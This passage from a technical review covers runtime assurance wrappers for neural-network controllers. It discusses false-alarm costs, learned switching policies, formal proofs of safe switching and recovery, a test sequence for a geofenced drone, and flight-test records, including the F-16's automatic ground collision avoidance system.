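*f** = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (cost saved per failing run)/(cost of one false alarm).

The team assigned a cost of 1 to a reset and 0.1 to the time taken by a typical successful run. In one test, 13.7 per cent of runs failed. The monitor detected 88 per cent of the failures, but on average only at step 133 of 220, so stopping saved 0.08 per failing run. A false alarm cost 1.24 because it wasted a reset and required another attempt. The monitor would break even at a false-alarm rate of 1.01 per cent, but its actual rate was 7.25 per cent. Even for an ideal detector that recognised every failure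 at the first step, the break-even rate would be only 2.0 to 3.3 per cent of good runs.

The other response was temporary. The arm paused, put down or released what it was holding if necessary, drew back, and returned control to the network. Using this response instead of a reset cut the extra cost of the same alarms by a factor of 3.1 to 13.4, but no monitor was clearly cheaper than never intervening in the two main tests. Alarms are worth more when failures are common, and one monitor did save money by stopping and resetting in a test with a deliberately weakened network that failed 34 per cent of the time.

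These figures are weak evidence about safety, because every failure in the experiment was a run that timed out, and nothing broke. If a missed failure destroyed the robot, stopping would be worthwhile even at a much higher false-alarm rate. The same formula would apply, with a larger saving in the numerator.

Two other experiments measured how resuming affects success rates. In *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026), a simulated robot retreated for a set number of steps when its monitor triggered, then returned to the learned controller. A cooldown limited how soon it could retreat again. Over 50 tasks, the best settings raised success from 72.3 per cent to 77.5 per cent, even though the retreats used some of the allotted time. The 95 per cent interval for the gain is 2.3 to 8.1 percentage points, so the benefit is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

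*Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026) comes closest to a direct comparison. Five of its six interventions handed control back after 40 steps. Of these, the one using a learned corrector raised success by 12.7 percentage points, but pausing the arm or making the same fixed movement every time changed it by less than two points, so handing control back was not enough by itself to produce the gain. The sixth intervention, a planner that took over at an alarm and kept control to the end, lowered success by about 15 points. The researchers treat this result as evidence only of the effect's direction, because they had not saved the paired results of individual runs. The planner also differed from the other interventions in ways besides how long it kept control, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to its failure to hand control back.

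### Learning when to trigger

A designer who can't lower the false-alarm rate of each check can still choose better moments to act. Two studies used reinforcement learning to find these moments.

Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020) studied the most drastic kind of one-shot passivation in *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*. Their simulated six-rotor drone must stay inside a box of airspace. The fallback turns off the rotors and opens a parachute, so a nuisance trigger ends the mission. They made the wind strong enough that an unprotected drone left the box on about a quarter of its flights.

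At each step, the switching policy chooses between continuing and deploying the parachute. Its only penalties during training are 1 point if the drone leaves the box and *α* points if it deploys the parachute. The policy should therefore deploy the parachute when the chance of leaving the box is above roughly *α*, or about 10 per cent if *α* is 0.1. A designer can adjust the balance between safety and completed missions by changing *α*.

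The one-way switch made training difficult because reinforcement learning has to try random actions, and one random parachute deployment ends the flight. If 1 per cent of actions are random and half of those deploy the parachute, only about 8 per cent of 500-step flights finish. In early training the policy deployed the parachute on every flight, so it had no completed missions to learn from. The team solved this by starting from flights controlled by a simple rule, which deploys the parachute at a fixed distance from the edge of the box.

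Lazarus and colleagues then compared the learned policy with that rule under the same random winds, varying *α* and the distance. Their results, presented as curves without a table of figures, show that the learned policy kept the drone inside the box more often for a given chance of deploying the parachute. This is unsurprising, since the learned policy also takes account of speed and wind, and a drone flying along the edge of the box is in less danger than one flying towards it. A threshold based on speed and braking distance would have been a tougher comparison than a fixed distance.

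The policy is a weighted sum of nine quantities chosen from over 250 simulation variables. The team avoided neural networks so that engineers could inspect and verify the switch. But penalizing the drone for leaving the box does not prove that it will stay inside. The experiment covered one simple route and did not include fallbacks that return control, which the team left for future work.

Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, studied switching in both directions and tried to maximise the use of the untrusted controller. A policy earned a reward for each step in which that controller was in use, and a large penalty for an unsafe state. Their theorem gives a penalty large enough that breaking safety can never pay:

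penalty = *R*/(*γⁿ*(1 − *γ*)).

*R* is the largest reward for one step, *γ* is the factor that discounts rewards at each later step, and *n* is the number of possible states, which the team replaced in practice with the maximum length of a run. With a *γ* of 0.995, a reward of 1 and runs of 400 steps, the penalty is about 1,485. Discounting reduces the penalty to 200 at step 400, which equals the largest total reward possible even in an endless run. If the best policy under these rewards has a total of zero or more, it is safe.

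The team compared the learned switch with one based on reachability analysis, in 100 random simulated runs per scenario.

| Scenario | Untrusted controller in use, learned switch | Untrusted controller in use, reachability switch |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control behind another car | 65.3% | 19.5% |
| One vehicle following another in a plane | 56.6% | 7.4% |
| The same, with an obstacle | 52.5% | 77.9% |
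| Aircraft following another among obstacles | 89.0% | 48.1% |
| Four aircraft following a leader | 46.8% | 53.8% |

No run became unsafe with either switch. The learned switch gave much higher availability in three scenarios and lower availability in the other two, where Miller and colleagues say that training found a safe policy but not the best one. The theorem guarantees safety only for the best policy, which training may not find. The evidence that any trained policy is safe therefore comes from testing, and 100 runs without a failure cannot rule out a failure rate of up to 3 per cent.

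The learned switch is a neural network with over 500,000 parameters even in the simplest scenario, so the objection to learned monitors also applies to it. It could still help find better moments to return control if it ran alongside a verified monitor that it could not override.

The study also gives reason to doubt availability as a goal. When the team rewarded the cruise-control vehicle for staying in the right place behind the leader, use of the untrusted controller fell from 65.3 to 5.6 per cent and the vehicle followed slightly more closely, so the fallback did the job better in that scenario. Designers should check what the learned component contributes before they give up any safety to keep it running.

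### Nuisance triggers and operators' trust

The two-hour flight example has 0.36 nuisance triggers per hour and one excursion per 1,000 hours. Operators will therefore see, on average, 360 unnecessary passivations for each one that prevents an accident, and many will never see a necessary one.

ASTM's 2017 edition tells manufacturers to minimise nuisance triggers because they undermine users' confidence and reduce operational efficiency. Lost confidence becomes a safety problem when operators can turn the wrapper off, which was the worry with the F-16's ground collision system. If a wrapper prevents 95 per cent of collisions when on, but annoyed crews turn it off for 30 per cent of their flying, it would prevent about 67 per cent overall. A less sensitive wrapper that prevents 85 per cent when on, and stays on 98 per cent of the time, would prevent about 83 per cent.

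In NASA's recommendations, by contrast, Brat and Pai write that higher safety criticality "may mean a higher rate of false positive warnings is tolerable". They want the monitor's performance to be consistent with both its criticality and what the protected function has to achieve. They also recommend weighing the consequences of failure against the benefits of success when choosing a response. If a missed excursion could kill everyone on board, 360 unnecessary triggers may be acceptable in order to catch it.

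How reasonable it is to accept nuisance triggers depends on what happens after each one. In the example, a nuisance trigger takes the component out of service for 30 seconds if it may return, and for an average of 67 minutes under one-shot passivation, which is 134 times as long. If lost service were the only harm, a hazard serious enough to justify 360 nuisance triggers with return would justify fewer than three under one-shot passivation. Brat and Pai's wording also refers to warnings, which a crew can ignore, so it is weaker support for accepting a false alarm that switches off a working function, particularly if the fallback is more dangerous.

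The F-16's designers tolerated fewer nuisance triggers than this argument would suggest, even though the hazard was as serious as any. The pilot was alert most of the time, would usually avoid the ground without help, and could turn the system off. A drone has no pilot to avoid the ground or turn the system off, so its designer can tolerate more false alarms, provided that the fallback is safe.

Designers should set acceptable rates of missed detections and false alarms before tuning the monitor. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a hazard analysis of a neural network that flies one aircraft in formation with another, requires the wrapper to act only when necessary. Because no system is perfect, it recommends setting both rates during design. For a one-shot wrapper, the false-alarm rate should be set per mission, because even a very low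 rate per check can mean that the component is disabled on half of all flights.

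## Testing the switching logic and learning from systems in use

Once a designer has set acceptable rates of missed detections and false alarms, the developer needs evidence that the wrapper meets them. Mathematical proof can provide part of that evidence, because the switching logic is small and follows explicit rules. The developer still needs to test the proof's assumptions about the sensors, the brakes and the computer.

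### Proving that the switching is safe

In *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS* (2024), Slagel, White and colleagues at NASA proved general theorems about Simplex switching. They used a theorem prover, software that checks every step of a proof, and treated the learned component as a black box. Their monitor checks the system at least once every *τ* seconds, as a real one would, instead of continuously.

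According to their safety theorem, the system stays safe at all times if three conditions hold:

- At the start, the system is safe, and either the learned component may have control or the fallback can take over.
- Whatever the learned component does between two checks, the system stays safe and ends in a state where the component may continue or the fallback can take over.
- Once the fallback takes over from such a state, it keeps the system safe for as long as it runs.

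If the learned component may take control again, a fourth condition requires that the fallback give up control only in a state where the monitor permits the component. Engineers can reuse the theorem for any vehicle, but they have to prove the conditions again each time.

A separate theorem covers whether the machine-learning component can regain control. If, from every state in which the fallback takes over, at least one run of the fallback reaches a state that permits switching back, then at least one run of the whole system does too. This guarantee is weak, because a drone whose fallback reaches such a state in calm air but never in a headwind would satisfy it. Slagel and colleagues cite a stricter definition from a 2017 paper by Yang and others, in which a state is recoverable only if the fallback is certain to be safe and to eventually return control. The weaker theorem doesn't establish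 how reliably or quickly the component regains control, so testers have to find out.

The team applied the theorems to three drone examples. In one, a drone follows another and slows down if it gets too close. While trying to prove this safe, the team found that they had to add a requirement that the checking interval be no longer than the time the follower needs to slow from its highest speed to its lowest. With speeds between 10 and 20 metres per second and braking of 2.5 metres per second squared, for example, the limit is 4 seconds.

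The printed formula for the trigger distance in this example shows why thresholds are worth recalculating even when they come with a proof. With the same figures, it gives 20 metres plus the minimum spacing if the monitor checks continuously, but only 18.75 metres plus the spacing if it checks once a second. The follower can gain another 10 metres between checks, so the second distance should be 30 metres plus the spacing. This may be only a misprint, since the theorem prover checks the formula in its own files, but an engineer who copied the printed version into a monitor would get an unsafe threshold.

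In another example, a fixed-wing drone flies freely inside a circle. If it leaves the circle, the fallback turns it to face the centre and then flies it straight there. A warning ring surrounds the circle and must be at least as wide as the distance flown between checks plus the diameter of the turn. If the drone can fly at up to 15 metres per second in each of two perpendicular directions (about 21 overall), turns at 0.3 radians per second and checks its position every half second, the ring must be about 152 metres wide. The inner circle needs a radius of more than 200 metres, or the drone might circle the centre without ever facing it.

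The equations leave out wind. A steady wind of 5 metres per second would carry the drone about 105 metres during one full turn, which is most of the width of the ring. The remaining example, in which a drone dodges sideways to avoid an oncoming aircraft, has a similar gap because the proof assumes that the other aircraft holds its course and doesn't dodge to the same side.

### Proving recovery within a time limit

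*Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* (Nigam and Talcott, 2023) adds a deadline for the fallback to reduce the risk. It divides a vehicle's possible states into four levels of risk, called "safer", "safe", "unsafe" and "bad". The learned component has control at the "safer" level. When the risk rises to "safe", the fallback takes over and must bring the vehicle back to "safer" within a set number of control steps. The vehicle may pass through "unsafe" on the way but must never enter "bad".

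Their main theorem shows that if a single recovery always succeeds within the deadline, the vehicle will recover every time, however long it drives. This is because each recovery ends at the "safer" level, so the next one starts from the same conditions. The theorem assumes that the checks are frequent enough that the vehicle cannot enter and leave a "bad" state between two of them, and that the vehicle cannot jump past the "safe" level in one step.

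A single recovery takes only a few steps, so software can check every possible recovery for a counterexample. Nigam and Talcott tried this on a car that approaches a pedestrian crossing at up to 10 metres per second and checks its risk level every tenth of a second. The first search found a counterexample, a car moving very slowly about half a metre from the crossing, where the risk levels almost coincided because their margins shrank with speed. After the team redefined "safer" to include very slow and very distant cars, the fallback always recovered within five steps, but not always within four.

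The team then added errors to the car's estimate of the pedestrian's position. The proof still succeeded with errors of up to 12.5 per cent of the distance to the pedestrian, but failed at 33 and 50 per cent. A developer can therefore test whether the sensor's error stays within 12.5 per cent in the conditions the car will meet. If it doesn't, the proof no longer applies.

For a car following another, the result depended on how hard the leader might brake. If the leader slowed at no more than 2 metres per second squared, the software proved recovery within two steps. At 5 metres per second squared, a cautious fallback failed, but one that always braked as hard as possible passed. However, in that case the software did not prove within its one-hour limit that ten checks a second were enough, so the theorem doesn't apply yet and the developer can't count the result as a pass.

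Nigam and Talcott regard simulation as complementary to their proof method. The proof covers every version of a scenario that the engineers specified, such as every speed and distance in the stated range. The pedestrian in their scenario walks in a straight line at constant speed, so tests have to cover a pedestrian who turns back. Tests also have to check whether the finished software meets its specification.

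### A test sequence

Hobbs and colleagues describe a way to combine evidence about separate parts. Engineers show that each part delivers a guaranteed result if its inputs meet stated assumptions, then check that other parts guarantee those assumptions. The test sequence below applies the same idea, so each step relies only on parts that have already passed. Its figures are for the geofence drone, which has a trigger threshold of 46.5 metres and a return threshold of 121.5 metres.

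1. **Check the monitor alone.** Feed it recorded and artificial sensor data that cross the threshold at every speed, with the largest permitted delay and position error, and include missing and contradictory values. The monitor fails if it triggers late even once within its stated limits, accepts data that it should reject, or ever selects no source or two sources.

2. **Start the fallback from the worst states at the threshold.** For the drone, this means full speed straight at the fence, the strongest permitted wind, a weak battery, and a trigger that arises just after a check. The fallback fails if the drone crosses the fence, even if it comes back. If the design includes return, the fallback also fails if it cannot bring the drone to 121.5 metres on the energy left.

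3. **Inject faults into the learned component.** Make its commands jump to an extreme, freeze, arrive late, oscillate, or look normal but steer the wrong way. Also make the component use up the computer's processing time, since SOTER's simulated crashes occurred when the computer did not run the fallback in time. The wrapper fails if the drone leaves its bounds, if any faulty command reaches the motors after the switch, or if the fault slows or stops the monitor.

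4. **Provoke repeated triggers and returns.** Use a component that heads for the fence every time it regains control, and add noise to the measured position near both thresholds. The wrapper fails if it returns control too early, triggers again in less than the 5 seconds that the design promises, or exceeds its intervention limit. Testers should also restart the component and cycle its power. With one-shot passivation, any return before the mission ends is a failure.

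5. **Fly long missions with a healthy component and count nuisance triggers.** The wrapper fails if the share of missions with a nuisance trigger is above the limit set during design, or if the tests are too few to tell.

The last step can take a long time. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one mission in 100 has a nuisance trigger, the team needs 299 missions without any. If one occurs, it needs 473 missions in total. The team must also determine which triggers were nuisances. In simulation, it can do this by rerunning the mission from the moment of the trigger with the fallback disabled. If the learned component keeps the drone within its bounds, the passivation was not needed for safety.

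A team that sees too many nuisance triggers can reduce them by moving the threshold closer to the fence. The fallback then starts from worse states than those it was tested in, so the team has to repeat the sequence from the beginning.

Testing the fallback's starting states can also require an impractical number of runs. In He and Schumann's *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, each simulated run of an aircraft down a runway took about three minutes, so trying ten values for each of five variables would take almost seven months. Their software instead builds a statistical model from the runs so far and chooses the next ones near the estimated boundary between safe and unsafe results. This finds the dangerous region with far fewer runs, but it may miss a small unsafe area far from that boundary.

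### Keeping a taxiing aircraft on the runway

Researchers have used two aircraft, including He and Schumann's, to study a wrapped network during taxiing. On both, the network uses camera images to estimate how far the aircraft is from the runway's centreline, and a controller steers using that estimate.

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes the version built at the avionics company Collins Aerospace. The wrapper used four monitors and had to keep the aircraft on the runway while minimising unnecessary stops.

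| Monitor | How it works | When the wrapper uses it |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Adds up the measured velocity to estimate the distance from the centreline | Whenever it is available and accurate enough |
| Computer vision | Finds the centreline by conventional edge and pattern detection | When GPS is missing or less accurate, and to correct the GPS estimate |
| Inertial | Adds up the measured accelerations, starting from the best earlier estimate | When neither GPS nor computer vision is available |
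| Network confidence | Checks whether the camera image resembles the training data | To allow the aircraft to resume after slowing or stopping |

Using several monitors reduces unnecessary stops because the wrapper can still check the network when one drops out. The monitors also correct each other. For example, a GPS velocity error of 0.1 metres per second will put the estimated position off by 6 metres after a minute unless the computer vision monitor resets it.

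The fallback first slows the aircraft and then halts it if necessary. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance, so the wrapper can wait longer before it has to stop the aircraft. With braking of 2 metres per second squared, an aircraft needs 25 metres to stop from 10 metres per second but about 6 metres from 5 metres per second. In the meantime, the network's estimate may improve or the monitor's output may become more certain.

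The Collins team used badly trained networks to simulate the fault. One was trained only on morning images and steered at four in the afternoon, and another was trained only on afternoon images and steered at noon. The monitors intervened in both cases and kept the aircraft safe. These faults are more realistic than random commands because a network would make similar errors in service. But Cofer reports no rate of unnecessary stops, so the demonstration is evidence that the wrapper protects the aircraft but does not show whether it stops too often.

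He and Schumann used the X-Plane flight simulator to test their system, which has two networks and a conventional fallback. Its monitor checks a list of rules about once a second. Some rules concern the aircraft. For example, if it is already near the right edge of the runway, it must not keep pointing further right for more than 10 seconds. Others concern the network, whose estimates should neither freeze nor jump around, or the camera, whose image should not be too dark or blurred.

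The monitor tolerates short, infrequent violations of most rules because it would otherwise raise too many false alarms. The designer therefore has to leave extra room at the runway's edge for drift during a tolerated violation. For example, an aircraft that taxis at 5 metres per second and points 5 degrees to the right drifts more than 4 metres sideways in 10 seconds. Another rule limits how often the wrapper may switch back and forth between the same two functions.

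Tests at different times of day revealed a fault that ordinary tests might have missed. A network trained only on images taken at 9:00 performed well until about 14:00, when the aircraft began to cast a shadow across the runway in front of the camera. He and Schumann therefore restricted the system to use between 9:00 and 14:30. The later limit seems lenient, since performance began to fall at about 14:00.

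They also placed a simulated patch of dirt at different points on the camera lens. The first network performed better overall but failed when the dirt covered certain critical areas. When dirt appears in one of those areas, the wrapper switches to the second network, which performed worse overall but is less sensitive to dirt. The aircraft can then continue under a network instead of falling back, which preserves availability.

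However, the second network is not an assured fallback. It is safe only as long as the monitor can detect its errors, and the monitor does this with the help of navigation data that He and Schumann do not count as verified. A certified system would need a trusted measurement of the aircraft's position. The study presents rules and maps of where each network fails, but it does not report measurements of how often the aircraft stops or leaves the runway under the complete system.

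### Flight tests of an operational design domain monitor

The German Aerospace Center tested a similar idea on a real aircraft. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical air taxi that must not land if people are on the landing pad. A network checks images from a downward-facing camera for people. If it misses someone, the aircraft may land on them, and if it detects someone who isn't there, the aircraft has to wait or go elsewhere.

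A monitor checks whether the network is operating within its design domain, which covers heights of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 metres per second and camera angles within 10 degrees of vertical. The aircraft must also stay inside a geofence, partly to keep the camera over the kind of ground the network was trained on. The team based the limits on the available training data and engineering judgement.

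In October 2022, the team flew a six-rotor drone 12 times at the test centre in Cochstedt, with mannequins in place of people. On six of the flights, they deliberately broke at least one limit, for example by flying at 80 metres or tilting the camera by 45 degrees. They labelled a random 587 of the 6,993 images recorded to measure the network's performance.

| Images | Share of detections that were correct (precision) | Share of mannequins detected (recall) |
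|---|---|---|
| All labelled images | 74% | 51% |
| Images within the design domain | 96% | 87% |

Rejecting images outside the domain therefore removes many of the errors. The improvement depends partly on how many difficult flights the team included, so it would differ in normal service. Even within the domain, the network missed 13 per cent of the mannequins, and this monitor cannot detect those errors because the height, speed and angle are all acceptable. A hovering aircraft can photograph the same spot many times, but if the network misses a person in one image, it may well miss them in the next.

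On the last flight, the researchers put three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a blurred camera. Brightness, saturation and contrast barely changed, but the images had far fewer edges. On a scale from 0 to 1, the edge measure never exceeded 0.01 with the tape and never fell below 0.1 without it. A threshold between those values would have distinguished the blurred images from the clear ones in this test without machine learning. Other causes of blur, such as a slightly misted lens, might produce values in between.

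The tests covered detection but not the handover to a human pilot, so how well a pilot would respond remains untested. The drone's monitor was not connected to the autopilot and ran on the same computer as the network. In the team's design, the wrapper discards the network's output when the monitor detects a violation, and the pilot, who can still see the camera image, takes over. A display warns the pilot and counts the recent violations.

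Torens and colleagues also ask whether EASA's wording on passivation allows the network to return after a recovery, or whether it must stay off after going wrong once. They point out that if it must stay off, a network that often leaves its design domain would rarely be available. The developer would then need a more reliable network, a fallback that is nearly as good, or a narrower range of operations.

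### The F-16's ground collision avoidance system

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System has a much longer record. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, it locates the aircraft with GPS and inertial navigation, looks up the terrain ahead on a stored map, and reduces that terrain to a profile of its highest points. It takes control when its simulated recovery would otherwise meet that profile. The recovery is always the same manoeuvre, a roll and a 5 g pull-up. Hobbs and colleagues note that pilots trusted this manoeuvre because it matched their own training.

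The system returns control to the pilot as soon as the aircraft is certain to clear the terrain. It alerts the pilot when a recovery starts and ends, and the pilot can interrupt the recovery at any time. To limit nuisance recoveries, the designers used the 1.5-second threshold derived from pilots' reactions. They also required a record of every recovery so that engineers could examine it.

The US Air Force made 103 test flights before the system entered service, with 1,670 automatic recoveries and no failures, according to its Air Combat Command. If those recoveries were independent and typical, the true failure rate is below about 1 in 560 recoveries, with 95 per cent confidence.

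By May 2016, more than 600 F-16s had the system, and it had saved four pilots. Its manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, later put the total at 10 pilots and nine aircraft, in a post quoted by Defence Blog. Before the system entered service, DefenceTalk reported a forecast that it would save 10 people and 14 aircraft over the F-16's remaining life, so it has already saved as many people as forecast. The Air Force's research laboratory, AFRL, reports that the F-35 received the system in 2019. According to Asia Times, 92 per cent of the US Air Force's fleet had the software at a time when it had not yet saved an F-35A. Aviation Week (2026) reports that the US Navy is about to install it on two aircraft types.

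The saves are good evidence that the system works when it is needed, especially those in which the pilot was unconscious. But a count of saves leaves out unnecessary recoveries, so it does not measure how well the designers limited them.

### What carries over from a human pilot to a network

The system overrides a human pilot, but its calculation doesn't depend on who is flying, so it would work the same way if a network were steering towards the ground. A designer can therefore copy its late trigger, its single well-tested manoeuvre and its rules about when not to act. However, the system works because it has a trusted map of the terrain. An air taxi has no stored map of the people on a landing pad, so the system's record on the F-16 provides little support for wrappers that have to check a network's perception.

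A wrapper may also have to act much more often for a network than for a pilot. Pilots rarely fly towards the ground by mistake, so a recovery that might fail once in 560 attempts still prevents nearly all such crashes. If a wrapper had to correct a network every 10 flight hours, the same failure rate would mean a crash about every 5,600 hours. The developer of a wrapped network would need far more than 1,670 successful recoveries to support a claim of safety.

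The case for giving control back is also weaker for a network than for a pilot. A distracted pilot will notice a 5 g pull-up, and one who passed out may wake up, so either is likely to fly differently afterward. A network that receives the same input again will respond the same way.

The F-16's pilot can also interrupt a recovery or switch the system off, which is reasonable because the pilot may have information that the system lacks. A learned component must not be able to interrupt or switch off its wrapper. A network also lacks an alert pilot's natural point at which an early recovery becomes a nuisance, so the designer has to define one, for example by replaying each trigger without the fallback.

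The F-16's record also covers only short recoveries, in which the system flies the aircraft for a few seconds. A fallback under one-shot passivation usually has to fly the aircraft until it lands.
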